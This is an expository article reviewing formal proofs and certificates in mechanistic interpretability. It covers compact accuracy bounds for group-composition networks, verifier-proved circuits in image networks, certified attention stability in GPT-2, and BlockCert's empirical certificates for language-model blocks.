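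### Rearranging four objects

There are 24 ways to rearrange four objects in a row. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 24, and any rearrangement can be undone. Mathematicians call such a collection a *group*. The network receives two rearrangements, each represented only by a label, and has to output the result of doing one after the other.

Four objects have 24 rearrangements, which give 24² = 576 possible inputs. Most of the experiments use five objects, which have 120 rearrangements and give 14,400 inputs. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit looks up one number for each of the two rearrangements, adds the numbers and applies ReLU. The result raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.

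### Two explanations that predict the same scores

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. A rearrangement of four objects can be written as a 4 by 4 table of zeros and ones, and multiplying two tables combines their rearrangements. To score a possible answer, the network would multiply the product by the table that undoes that answer, then add up the diagonal entries. This sum, the *trace*, counts the objects that return to where they started. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. The matrices they found are smaller than these tables but work the same way. In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores.

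In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for this matrix multiplication and found it only in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that each unit tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain set, called a *coset*. One such set contains every rearrangement that moves the object in place 1 to place 3.

Suppose a unit gives places 1 to 4 the values 3, 1, −1 and −3. The first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to some other place, and the unit subtracts that place's value. The second rearrangement moves an object into place 3, and the unit adds the value of the place it came from. The total is 0 exactly when these two places are the same, which means the combined rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to place 3. When the total is positive, the unit lowers the score of every answer that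 includes this move.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from a network's outputs alone. Counting the moves that an answer shares with the true result gives the same number as the trace, so a network that uses cosets can produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices.

Stander and colleagues therefore intervened in 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers representing one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the sign for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the networks more confident in the right answers. These results fit the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, which can't be using cosets because 53 is prime and the group has no useful ones. The pattern of results was the same, so passing the tests was weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing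 them could have refuted it.

### How the units work together

ReLU causes a problem for the coset explanation. If the first rearrangement swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3, the object that starts in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3.

- The unit for "1 to 3" calculates 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because the move happens.
- The unit for "1 to 1" calculates 3 − 1 = 2 and lowers the score of answers with this move.
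- The unit for "1 to 2" calculates −1 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The move is wrong, but the unit misses it.

Stander and colleagues suggest that other units with the opposite signs make up for such misses. Wu and colleagues found a more efficient arrangement. In the simplest case, the network has one unit for each possible move, and all the units use the same list of values.

That is enough to catch every wrong answer. Any answer consists of four moves, so four units test it. Across them, each of the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 is added once and subtracted once, so the four totals sum to 0. All four totals are 0 for the right answer. A wrong answer has at least one nonzero total, and since the totals sum to 0, at least one must be positive. A unit with a positive total lowers that answer's score.

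Each place corresponds to a corner of a tetrahedron, and its shared value is the height of that corner, measured in some direction. The 24 rearrangements correspond to the tetrahedron's rotations and reflections, which can be written as 3 by 3 matrices that move the four corners onto one another. Wu and colleagues call the corners, written as vectors, a *ρ-set*, where ρ stands for the set of matrices. They extracted such a tetrahedron from the weights of networks trained on four objects.

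Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's numbers have the ρ-set form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions, one based on matrices and the other on cosets. Both earlier teams described the individual units correctly but left out how the units fit together.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks trained on permutations of five objects learn one set of 4 by 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The smallest ρ-set for the first has 5 vectors and needs 5² = 25 units, while the smallest for the second has 10 vectors and needs 10² = 100 of the 128 units in Wu and colleagues' networks.

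### From explanation to program

Wu and colleagues wrote one program for the coset explanation and another for ρ-sets. Each program takes a network's weights and a list of labels for what each unit is supposed to do, and computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. False labels can lower the bound but can't push it above the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* describes this kind of program. The soundness proofs are written by hand rather than machine-checked, and they ignore rounding.

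Both programs follow the same plan:

1. Use the labels to build an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. For each input, find an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can shift that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible shift.

For ρ-sets, the second step takes very little work. In the example with four objects, the closest wrong answer scores 2 below the right one for every input, because combining the rearrangements only changes which place each value belongs to. The program therefore only has to run the idealised network on one input. Brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the ρ-set program takes time proportional to the square.

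The coset program has less information to use because the coset explanation doesn't specify the values that a unit uses, how strongly the unit affects each answer, or what the network's constants do. The program has to assume the worst case for all three. Wu and colleagues trained separate networks without the constants to make verification easier. They don't describe a program for the matrix explanation, which treats the ReLU step as a black box.

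These are the results for 100 networks trained on five objects:

| Method | Average accuracy bound | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | – |

The ρ-set program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks. An automatic procedure finds the labels by clustering the units' weights, and the running time excludes this step. The clustering is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound, which is legitimate because the labels come from the prover.

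A tight bound supports an explanation only if the program needed the explanation to avoid checking every case. The speed therefore matters, even though saving a second and a half has no practical value.

### What a bound of 0% means

The ρ-set program proved nothing about roughly half of the networks, although brute force showed that they were accurate. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that don't fit the explanation. In some, the units don't share one list of values, so the four totals no longer have to sum to 0. Others have no unit for some of the moves, so a wrong answer might not be penalized. Either defect breaks the argument the proof depends on. Inspecting the failed proofs thus revealed networks for which the explanation was wrong or incomplete. All 100 networks fit the two earlier descriptions, so checking those descriptions alone wouldn't have revealed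 any difference between the networks.

A proof can also fail to give a strong bound when the explanation is right. The averages in the table imply that the 45 networks with bounds of at least 95% are all among the 55 that fit. The bounds for the other ten must then average between about 54% and 77%, even though the explanation appears to hold for those networks. These bounds are probably loose because the program assumes that small deviations from the idealised network all add up in the worst way.

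The coset program's 0% is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues caution that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a program is an informal step. They also wrote this program themselves, though they were criticising the coset explanation, and a supporter of it might have written one that proves a tighter bound. The result is good evidence that the published coset explanation leaves out something a proof needs, but it doesn't refute what the explanation includes.

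Results on other groups were mixed. The ρ-set program gave useful bounds for some networks trained on rearrangements of four objects, but 48% of the networks trained on that group didn't fit the explanation. Among networks trained on a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, 78% didn't fit. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the networks' loss, which depends partly on how confident the answers are, but got no meaningful result.

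### Addition as the area under a curve

The transformers that find the largest of several numbers have no feed-forward layer. Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps such as ReLU seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of 512 ReLU units in a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59.

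Earlier researchers had worked out most of the network's method. The network places the numbers around a circle and takes the midpoint of the two inputs' positions. The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the inputs' angles, so the ReLU layer has to double it. The researchers confirmed the doubling by running the layer on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs, but this check doesn't explain how the layer doubles the angle.

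Yip and colleagues found that each unit has its own angle φ. If θ is the midpoint's angle and γ is the angle of a possible answer, the unit adds roughly this much to the answer's score:

width · ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ)

(When the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the circle, the first cosine changes sign, but the result is the same.) The width is a number that depends on the unit's weights. This is the area of a rectangle, and the units' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the rectangles therefore approximates the area under a curve, as in a first calculus course. The exact area is

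⅔ · cos(2θ − γ)

which is largest when γ = 2θ, the angle of the right answer.

The explanation makes it possible to bound the layer's error without running the layer on any input. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a unit's angle, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences gives one bound that holds for every pair of numbers and every answer. The work of computing this bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, while brute force runs the whole layer on every pair.

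In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the curve's average area, but the bound was 48% to 70%. The bound is loose because rectangles that overlap in one place partly make up for gaps nearby, and the researchers don't know how to account for this with little computation. They count any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, but this one covers one part of one layer's output and doesn't prove that the network gets any sum right.

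In this case, someone who looked only at the network's scores might have wrongly concluded that the layer doesn't use midpoints at all. When the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, so the right answer's lead should almost vanish. A formula without this weakness fits the scores better, accounting for 98% of their variation instead of 86%. However, most units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this second signal helps when the first one fades.

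### Larger and less mathematical tasks

Nobody seems to have published a compact proof that gives a useful accuracy bound for a larger network or for a less mathematical task. Later work on groups includes *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which extends the task to longer sequences of group elements, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which covers arbitrary finite groups. Both study what networks learn in training and don't certify particular trained networks.

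The closest attempt for language models is *Interactions between crosscoder features*, whose proofs depend on how well a crosscoder describes the model. The crosscoder's description gets worse in deeper layers. Replacing the model's own activations with it preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

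## Circuits proved to match the network over a region of inputs

A compact proof needs an account of how the whole network works, which nobody has for most networks. Explaining a behaviour with a circuit requires only the smaller claim that certain parts of the network produce the behaviour and the others don't matter. A verifier can test that claim without information about what the parts do. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition, to find circuits that match an image network at every point in a region of inputs.

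### Testing a circuit on samples

Researchers usually find circuits by experiment. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for language models. It starts from pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. For each connection between two components, the researcher either keeps the message it carries on the clean prompt or swaps in the message from the corrupted one. If the model still behaves as it did on the clean prompt, the connections that kept their messages form a circuit. With image networks, researchers often ablate with zeros or averages instead. Both methods are forms of *patching*.

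Such a test can miss failures even right next to a sampled input, and its result depends on the replacement values. For example, if a unit always returns about 5, setting it to 0 puts the network in a state that no input produces. Researchers also can't compare their circuits with the right answer, because, as Tan and colleagues point out, there is no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers.

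### Two guarantees

Let f be the network and C the circuit. Write f_C(z | a) for the circuit's output on input z when the removed parts have the values a. *Input robustness* fixes a, usually at zero, and requires

‖f_C(z | a) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here δ is a tolerance and Z is a region, such as all pictures that differ by at most ε in each pixel from one of a few given pictures.

*Patching robustness* fixes the input at one of the given pictures, x, and varies the removed parts:

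‖f_C(x | a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every a that the removed parts produce on some input in Z

In the earlier three-unit network, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 2), the circuit is the first two units. Setting the third unit to 0 makes the output too low by 5 · ReLU(x − 2). This error is at most 0.5 for x from −1 to 2.1, so the circuit is input-robust on that region with δ = 0.5. If the region extends to 3, the error reaches 5.

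To check patching robustness, we fix the input at x = 1, where the network returns 1. Over the region from −1 to 2.1, the third unit returns values from 0 to 0.1, so the patched circuit returns between 1 and 1.5. A tolerance of 0.5 is again enough.

### One network that contains both

Since a verifier takes one network at a time, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input z, and the verifier has to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

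To check patching robustness, the full network gets any z in the region, while the circuit gets the fixed picture x. Extra connections copy the removed parts' values from the full network into the circuit. The verifier compares the circuit's output with f(x), which is a known number. A version with three copies checks both guarantees at once.

Joining the networks makes verification harder because linear bounds treat two copies of the same unit as unrelated. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and both halves contain the unit ReLU(x). The copies always cancel, but the upper line for one is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for the other is αx, so the best provable bound on their difference is ½. The verifier has to split on the unit to prove that the difference is 0.

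Like translation validation, a successful proof relates two programs on a stated set of inputs, so it is an equivalence certificate in the earlier sense. The simpler program is a piece of the network, so nobody has to invent it. But that piece is still a neural network, and the proof doesn't explain how it works.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network always matches itself, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components are:

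v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six components. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network computes x₂. A circuit matches if it also computes x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | What breaks the match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | All six |
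| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | (No smaller circuit matches) | v₁ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output. The full set of six is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v₆ doesn't change the output.

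A locally minimal circuit may still contain components it doesn't need. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, no component can be removed on its own, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. Even two subset-minimal circuits may give different explanations of how the network works. One uses x₂ directly, while the other computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂). Both are correct, so a researcher who found only one might mistake it for the only explanation.

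### Searching with a verifier

The basic search starts with the whole network and goes through the components once, removing each one if the verifier proves that the remaining components still match the network. With n components, this takes n calls to the verifier. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing guarantees a locally minimal circuit but can take n(n + 1)/2 calls. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n calls. For a network with 72 components, the single pass takes 72 calls, repeated passes take up to 2,628, and the binary search takes 7.

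A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The toy network lacks this property, called *monotonicity*, because v₁ alone matches but v₁ with v₂ doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when the circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any mixture of values the components can take separately is also possible together. This is because putting a component back only gives it its value on the current input, which the patching guarantee already covers.

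The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. In the three-unit network, the first unit returns 1 at x = 1 and the second returns 1 at x = −1, but no input makes both return 1. The experiments don't test this condition, so they don't establish that the circuits are subset-minimal.

The search that needs the most computation looks for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks the match. Suppose removing A breaks it, and so does removing B and C together. Under monotonicity, every matching circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so none has fewer than two components. If A and B alone pass the verifier's check, they form a smallest possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues ran this search on a network for handwritten digits, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. It took thousands of verifier calls per picture, but in some runs it showed that the basic search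 had already found a circuit of the smallest possible size.

### Small networks and small regions

The main experiments used four image networks. The researchers took three test pictures at a time, usually from the same class, and searched for one circuit that matched the network on inputs around all three. They compared it with a circuit found by the same search when it tested only the three pictures. The table covers input robustness, with removed parts set to zero.

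| Network | Components | ε | δ | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled → proved | Time for proved circuit (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 2 | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 |

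The sampled search took less than half a second. Hadad and colleagues report that 100% of the proved circuits are robust, but the method ensures this by removing a component only when verification succeeds. More interestingly, the guarantee adds little to a circuit's size. For traffic signs, proved circuits average less than one filter more than sampled ones, although nearly three quarters of the sampled circuits fail.

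Circuits grow quickly as the region gets larger. For the digits, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 out of 31 neurons, which leaves out so few that the circuit hardly explains the network.

The tolerances are also large. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, so raising one score by 2 multiplies that class's odds against any other by about 7, and raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 150. For the three classifiers, the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class, so the circuit's other scores could be quite different from the network's, and it might even choose another class. When the researchers required all ten digit scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the circuits needed 28.1 of the 31 neurons on average.

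The patching results need more caution because they leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time, which was 31% of cases for the photographs. Among the remaining cases, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust, depending on the network. The proved circuits for digits were smaller than the others, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero patching, and halving ε to 0.005 reduced them to 11.3.

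This happens because a small patching region makes the guarantee easy to satisfy. If ε were 0, the "removed" parts would keep the values they have on x, and a circuit with no components would match the network perfectly. In the blocking-set experiment, which also required input robustness, one run returned an empty circuit, and the researchers excluded it. A patching-robust circuit may therefore be small only because the other parts hardly change near that picture, even if they matter to the network's output.

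### A proof without a certificate

Hadad and colleagues don't describe any proof file or separate checker, so a user has to trust the verifier, α,β-CROWN. This verifier once handled average pooling incorrectly. The traffic-sign network uses average pooling, but the bug wouldn't have affected it because its pooling windows don't overlap.

A certificate should be possible, because the joined network for digits is an ordinary ReLU network, and Marabou can already write proofs for those. Only the final circuit would need a proof, however many circuits the search had tried. Local minimality is even simpler to show. For each component, the prover could supply an input on which the circuit fails without it, and anyone could check that by running the two networks. Timeouts would leave some components without such an input. The verifier had 45 seconds of splitting per query, and when it can't decide,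 the only safe choice is to keep the component, which may be unnecessary.

The guarantees also assume a fixed set of example pictures, and a different set might produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by running a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and counting how often each component appears. If a component's count is decisive enough, a limited number of changes to the examples can't alter the decision about whether to include it. The method leaves out components whose counts are not decisive enough. Since the counts come from random samples, the guarantee is statistical. It also covers only the stability of the discovery method's results, so a stable circuit could still fail to match the network on a nearby input.

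### Attention near a single input

α,β-CROWN can handle small image networks, but interpretability researchers mostly study language models, and many of their findings concern attention. They might observe, for example, that a certain attention head looks back at the previous occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to extend such observations from one input to a neighbourhood of it. They ask three questions about the shares of attention that a head gives to the tokens:

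- Does the same token always get the largest share? (Or do the same k tokens always get the k largest?)
- Do certain chosen tokens always get at least a share τ between them?
- How far can the entropy of the shares vary? Entropy is 0 when one token gets everything and highest when all tokens get the same.

Knowing that the shares add up to one helps with all three. Suppose the first token's share lies between 0.40 and 0.55, the second's between 0.20 and 0.40, and the third's between 0.25 and 0.30. These ranges alone allow the first and second tokens to tie at 0.40. But the first token's share is at least 0.40 and the third's is at least 0.25, so the second's is at most 0.35 and a tie is impossible.

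To get such ranges, Zhang and colleagues write each number in the input as its original value plus ε times a variable between −1 and 1. They then express later quantities as polynomials in these variables, plus error terms and constraints. A set described this way is called a *constrained polynomial zonotope*. This form suits attention scores because they are products of quantities that depend on the input, and polynomials can represent such products exactly.

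For the question about the largest share, softmax doesn't matter, because the token with the highest score always gets the most attention. Suppose a rival token's score minus the top token's score is

−1 + 0.5p + 0.3pq − 0.4q²

where p and q are two of the variables. The second term is at most 0.5, the third is at most 0.3, and the last is never positive because q² is never negative. The total is at most −0.2, so the rival never wins. A method that treated the two factors of q² as unrelated would allow the last term to reach 0.4, and the proof would fail.

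The table shows how often the method certified that the top token stays the same. The last column gives the share of cases in which an extensive search found no counterexample, so a sound method can't certify a larger share.

| Model | Parameters | Attention layer | ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,218 | First | 0.02 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
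| GPT-2 | 124 million | First | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The texts for BERT-tiny and GPT-2 were only eight tokens long, and GPT-2 medium still took about 45 minutes per text.

### Certificates that an attack can break

Zhang and colleagues certify predictions by GPT-2, which is far larger than any transformer in the verification competition, but most of their results aren't proofs. From the second layer on, they approximate all the earlier layers by a linear function around the original input. They estimate a bound on the approximation error from 30 sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified two of GPT-2's next-token predictions that an attack then changed. They raised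 the factor to 2, and attacks on 450 predictions by BERT-tiny and GPT-2 then contradicted no certificate.

They also derive a true bound on the error. On a small test model, this bound was always at least 75 times as large as the estimate, and they argue from this that soundness is preserved. But an estimate below a valid bound may still be smaller than the actual error. Using the true bound instead would solve the problem, though very little could probably be certified that way.

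The first layer needs no such estimate, but its results are contradictory. In 95.4% of 480 cases for GPT-2 with ε = 0.001, the method certified that the chosen tokens keep their share of attention, but this property held under attack in only 89.0%. If both figures use the same criterion, at least 31 certificates are false. With ε = 0.005, the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%, so at least 195 certificates are false on the same assumption. The certified ranges for entropy are also narrower on average than the ranges the attacks found, which is impossible if the bounds are valid. Zhang and colleagues present the higher percentage as an advantage of their method and state elsewhere that it produced no unsound results. A separate checker would have been useful for testing these certificates.

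The results about the top token don't show this contradiction in GPT-2's first layer. Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in that layer that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified in 2023 as detecting repeated tokens. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, with ε = 0.0005, they certified that head 10 keeps its top token in every sentence, but could certify head 1 in only one, though a missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable. The heads also differed on the unaltered sentences, where head 10 showed the expected pattern in all 60 and head 1 in only 36, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the difference as invisible to ordinary inspection.

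An attention head's stability is not a measure of its importance. In a toy model with two heads, the head with less stable attention was more useful because the task required attention to move with the input. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when the certificates were used to choose which head to remove, compared with 78.5% for a standard gradient-based rule.

### Neighbourhoods with one sentence in them

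The neighbourhoods consist of small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary, the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most, while ε is 0.001 or 0.002. Replacing even one word would therefore lead far outside the region, so the original sentence is the only real text in it. Such a certificate is relevant to an attacker who can alter the vectors directly, but it doesn't show that a head behaves the same way on similar sentences.

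Zhang and colleagues also tried regions that do contain other sentences. Each region covered five paraphrases of the same length and every blend between them, and was up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual neighbourhood. In BERT-tiny's first layer, they certified a constant top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases.

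## BlockCert's certificates for language models

In *BlockCert*, Sandro Andric certifies parts of language models larger than those Zhang and colleagues studied, including TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion). His laptop prepared five parts of TinyLlama in about 30 seconds. BlockCert is much faster than Zhang and colleagues' method because its certificates establish far less.

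A *block* is one round of a transformer's processing, made up of an attention step and a small feed-forward network, or *MLP*. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and TinyLlama has 22. For each block, Andric produces a replacement made up of tables of weights that a short Python program applies in a fixed order.

### What the checker checks

Each replacement comes with a certificate, a text file that names the model, the block and a set of prompts. It gives the *error* for those prompts, which is the distance between the replacement's output vector and the original's when both receive the same input. It also gives two coverage figures:

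- *Activation coverage* is the share of tokens with an error below some tolerance, such as 0.01.
- *Loss coverage* depends on the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts each next token. It is the share of the original model's total loss that comes from tokens whose loss hardly changes when the replacement is swapped in.

A block normally passes if its activation coverage is at least 94% and its loss coverage at least 90%. The checker does three things:

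1. It computes hashes of the replacement's files and compares them with those in the certificate.
2. It reruns the prompts and recalculates the figures, allowing for small numerical differences.
3. It confirms that the figures justify the pass.

A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files that share the kind of hash Andric uses, so the hashes identify which files the figures describe. But they cover only the extracted files, and the certificate identifies the original model only by name. If a developer published new weights under the old name, every hash would still match.

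A hash also can't show which weights a company runs on its own servers. Showing this requires a cryptographic proof like those described earlier. According to *Sable* (2026), the proof has to show that an output follows from the prompt, a random seed that the server didn't choose, and weights fixed by a public commitment.

The second step repeats the experiment, so checking is only as easy as running the experiment was. The pass mark also allows serious errors. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the original model predicts five of them almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.01 each, while the others have a loss of 3 each. A replacement that ruined those five predictions and preserved the rest would have 95% activation coverage and over 99.9% loss coverage. It would pass because the rule doesn't limit the size of the errors on uncovered tokens.

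### Copies of the original weights

In all the experiments, the replacement is a copy of the original block, with the same structure and weights. It contains no simpler mechanism, so the certificate doesn't help to explain what the block does. Andric writes that the errors come only from numerical differences between the original program and his own.

Such differences are normal because of rounding. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of one model answering the same question on three systems. The scores differ on all three, and on one system they differ enough to change the predicted token.

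A better way to check a copy is to compare its weights with the published ones. If the weights match and both programs implement the same formulas, the blocks give the same output on every input, apart from rounding. Running the prompts is still a useful test of whether Andric's program implements the formulas correctly.

The baseline test for GPT-2 small used two prompts and had an average error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For TinyLlama, Andric wrote ten "stress" prompts, including poetry, code and a legal contract, with 251 tokens in total. Block 15 had the lowest activation coverage, at about 94.5%, just above the pass mark. On one prompt with several safety-related phrases, its coverage fell to about 91%.

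Andric also assembled a complete TinyLlama from copied blocks and compared its *perplexity* with the original's. Both versions scored 253.1618 on the stress prompts, differing by about 0.00006. A perplexity of 253 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 253 equally likely tokens.

The vectors inside the model matched less well. In another test, which replaced selected blocks, the two versions differed by an average of 0.38 per layer and 2.03 in the worst layer. The largest single difference was 2.13, about 50 times the largest error the paper lists for any block. Perplexity may not reflect such differences because it averages over tokens, so better predictions for some tokens can offset worse ones for others. The differences may also barely affect the predictions. Andric doesn't give the usual length of these vectors, so it is hard to tell whether 2.13 is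 large.

### How errors build up

To get from single blocks to the whole model, Andric proved a theorem in Lean. It assumes that replacement i is never off by more than εᵢ when it gets the same input as the original. It also assumes that block i and its replacement never increase the distance between two inputs by more than a factor Lᵢ, the block's *stretch factor* (or Lipschitz bound). Then:

error after block i ≤ Lᵢ · (error before block i) + εᵢ

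The whole model's error is at most the sum of the blocks' errors, each multiplied by the stretch factors of all later blocks.

If 12 blocks each have an error of 0.001 and none of them stretches distances, the total error is at most 12 × 0.001 = 0.012. If each block can double distances, the bound is 0.001 after the first block, 0.003 after the second and 0.007 after the third. After the twelfth it is 0.001 × (2¹² − 1) = 4.095, about 341 times the bound without stretching.

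Lean has checked that the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of TinyLlama. To cover every input, the theorem needs errors and stretch factors that hold for every input, whereas the certificates contain errors measured on a few prompts. The measured errors would be enough for those prompts, but the theorem is unnecessary there because it's easier to run both models and compare them.

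Andric lists these figures for five of TinyLlama's blocks:

| Block | Error | Attention stretch, at most | MLP stretch, at most | Whole block, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

The MLP bounds come from auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses, and hold only within a ball of radius 1. Andric calculated the attention bounds from the weights. Even if all 22 blocks had the smallest whole-block bound, 160,000, the theorem would allow the first block's error of 0.002 to grow to about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶. This bound is vacuous, since the largest difference he observed was 2.13.

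Another of Andric's experiments shows how loose the bounds are. He scaled the output of block 15's MLP down to a third, and TinyLlama then explicitly refused three of 12 harmful requests, up from none. The edit changed the block's output by about 4.26 and the model's final vector by at most 42.23, so the six later blocks magnified the change at most about tenfold. With a stretch factor of 160,000 per block, the theorem's limit on that magnification is about 10³¹. The limit is so high because, as in the compact proofs, it assumes the worst case at every step.

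The errors in the table are also doubtful. The paper calls them worst cases, but they are close to the averages it reports elsewhere. For block 15, about 95% of tokens have an error below the tolerance, but the average error is 0.024. If the tolerance was 0.01, the remaining tokens must have an average error of roughly 0.3, so the true worst case is more than ten times the listed figure.

Better arithmetic wouldn't fix the stretch factors, because a useful bound has to apply to a limited region of inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite stretch factor over all possible inputs. GPT-2 rescales its vectors before each attention step, which limits their size. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that this rescaling can itself magnify differences without limit when the entries of a vector are almost equal.

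Developers can train a transformer to have a small stretch factor, but it then performs much worse. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 145 million parameters and kept its bound below 10. The model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, although the largest activation they saw in the resulting model on 393,000 tokens was only 160.

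### What "machine-checkable" means

Andric acknowledges most of these limits. He calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and writes that they guarantee nothing about other inputs. They are machine-checkable, but that term describes how someone confirms a claim, not how strong the claim is. It applies both to a finding that two models agreed on 251 tokens and to a proof that they agree on every possible text.

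The first kind of certificate is *empirical* and the second is *universal*. A few successful tests are weak evidence about other inputs, even if the prompts are a random sample, which Andric's were not. If a replacement works on all n random prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 78% for two prompts, 26% for ten and 0.3% for 1,000.

Experiments can support stronger claims if they control the probability of error. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested claims such as "some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer". They patched a set of heads with activations from another prompt and recorded how often the answer changed to match. They continue each experiment until the results are, say, 20 times as likely under a fixed mixture of possible mechanisms as under any mechanism that would make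 the claim false, which keeps the chance of certifying a false claim to at most 5%. Across seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. The claims are about success rates, so a circuit can still fail on some prompts.

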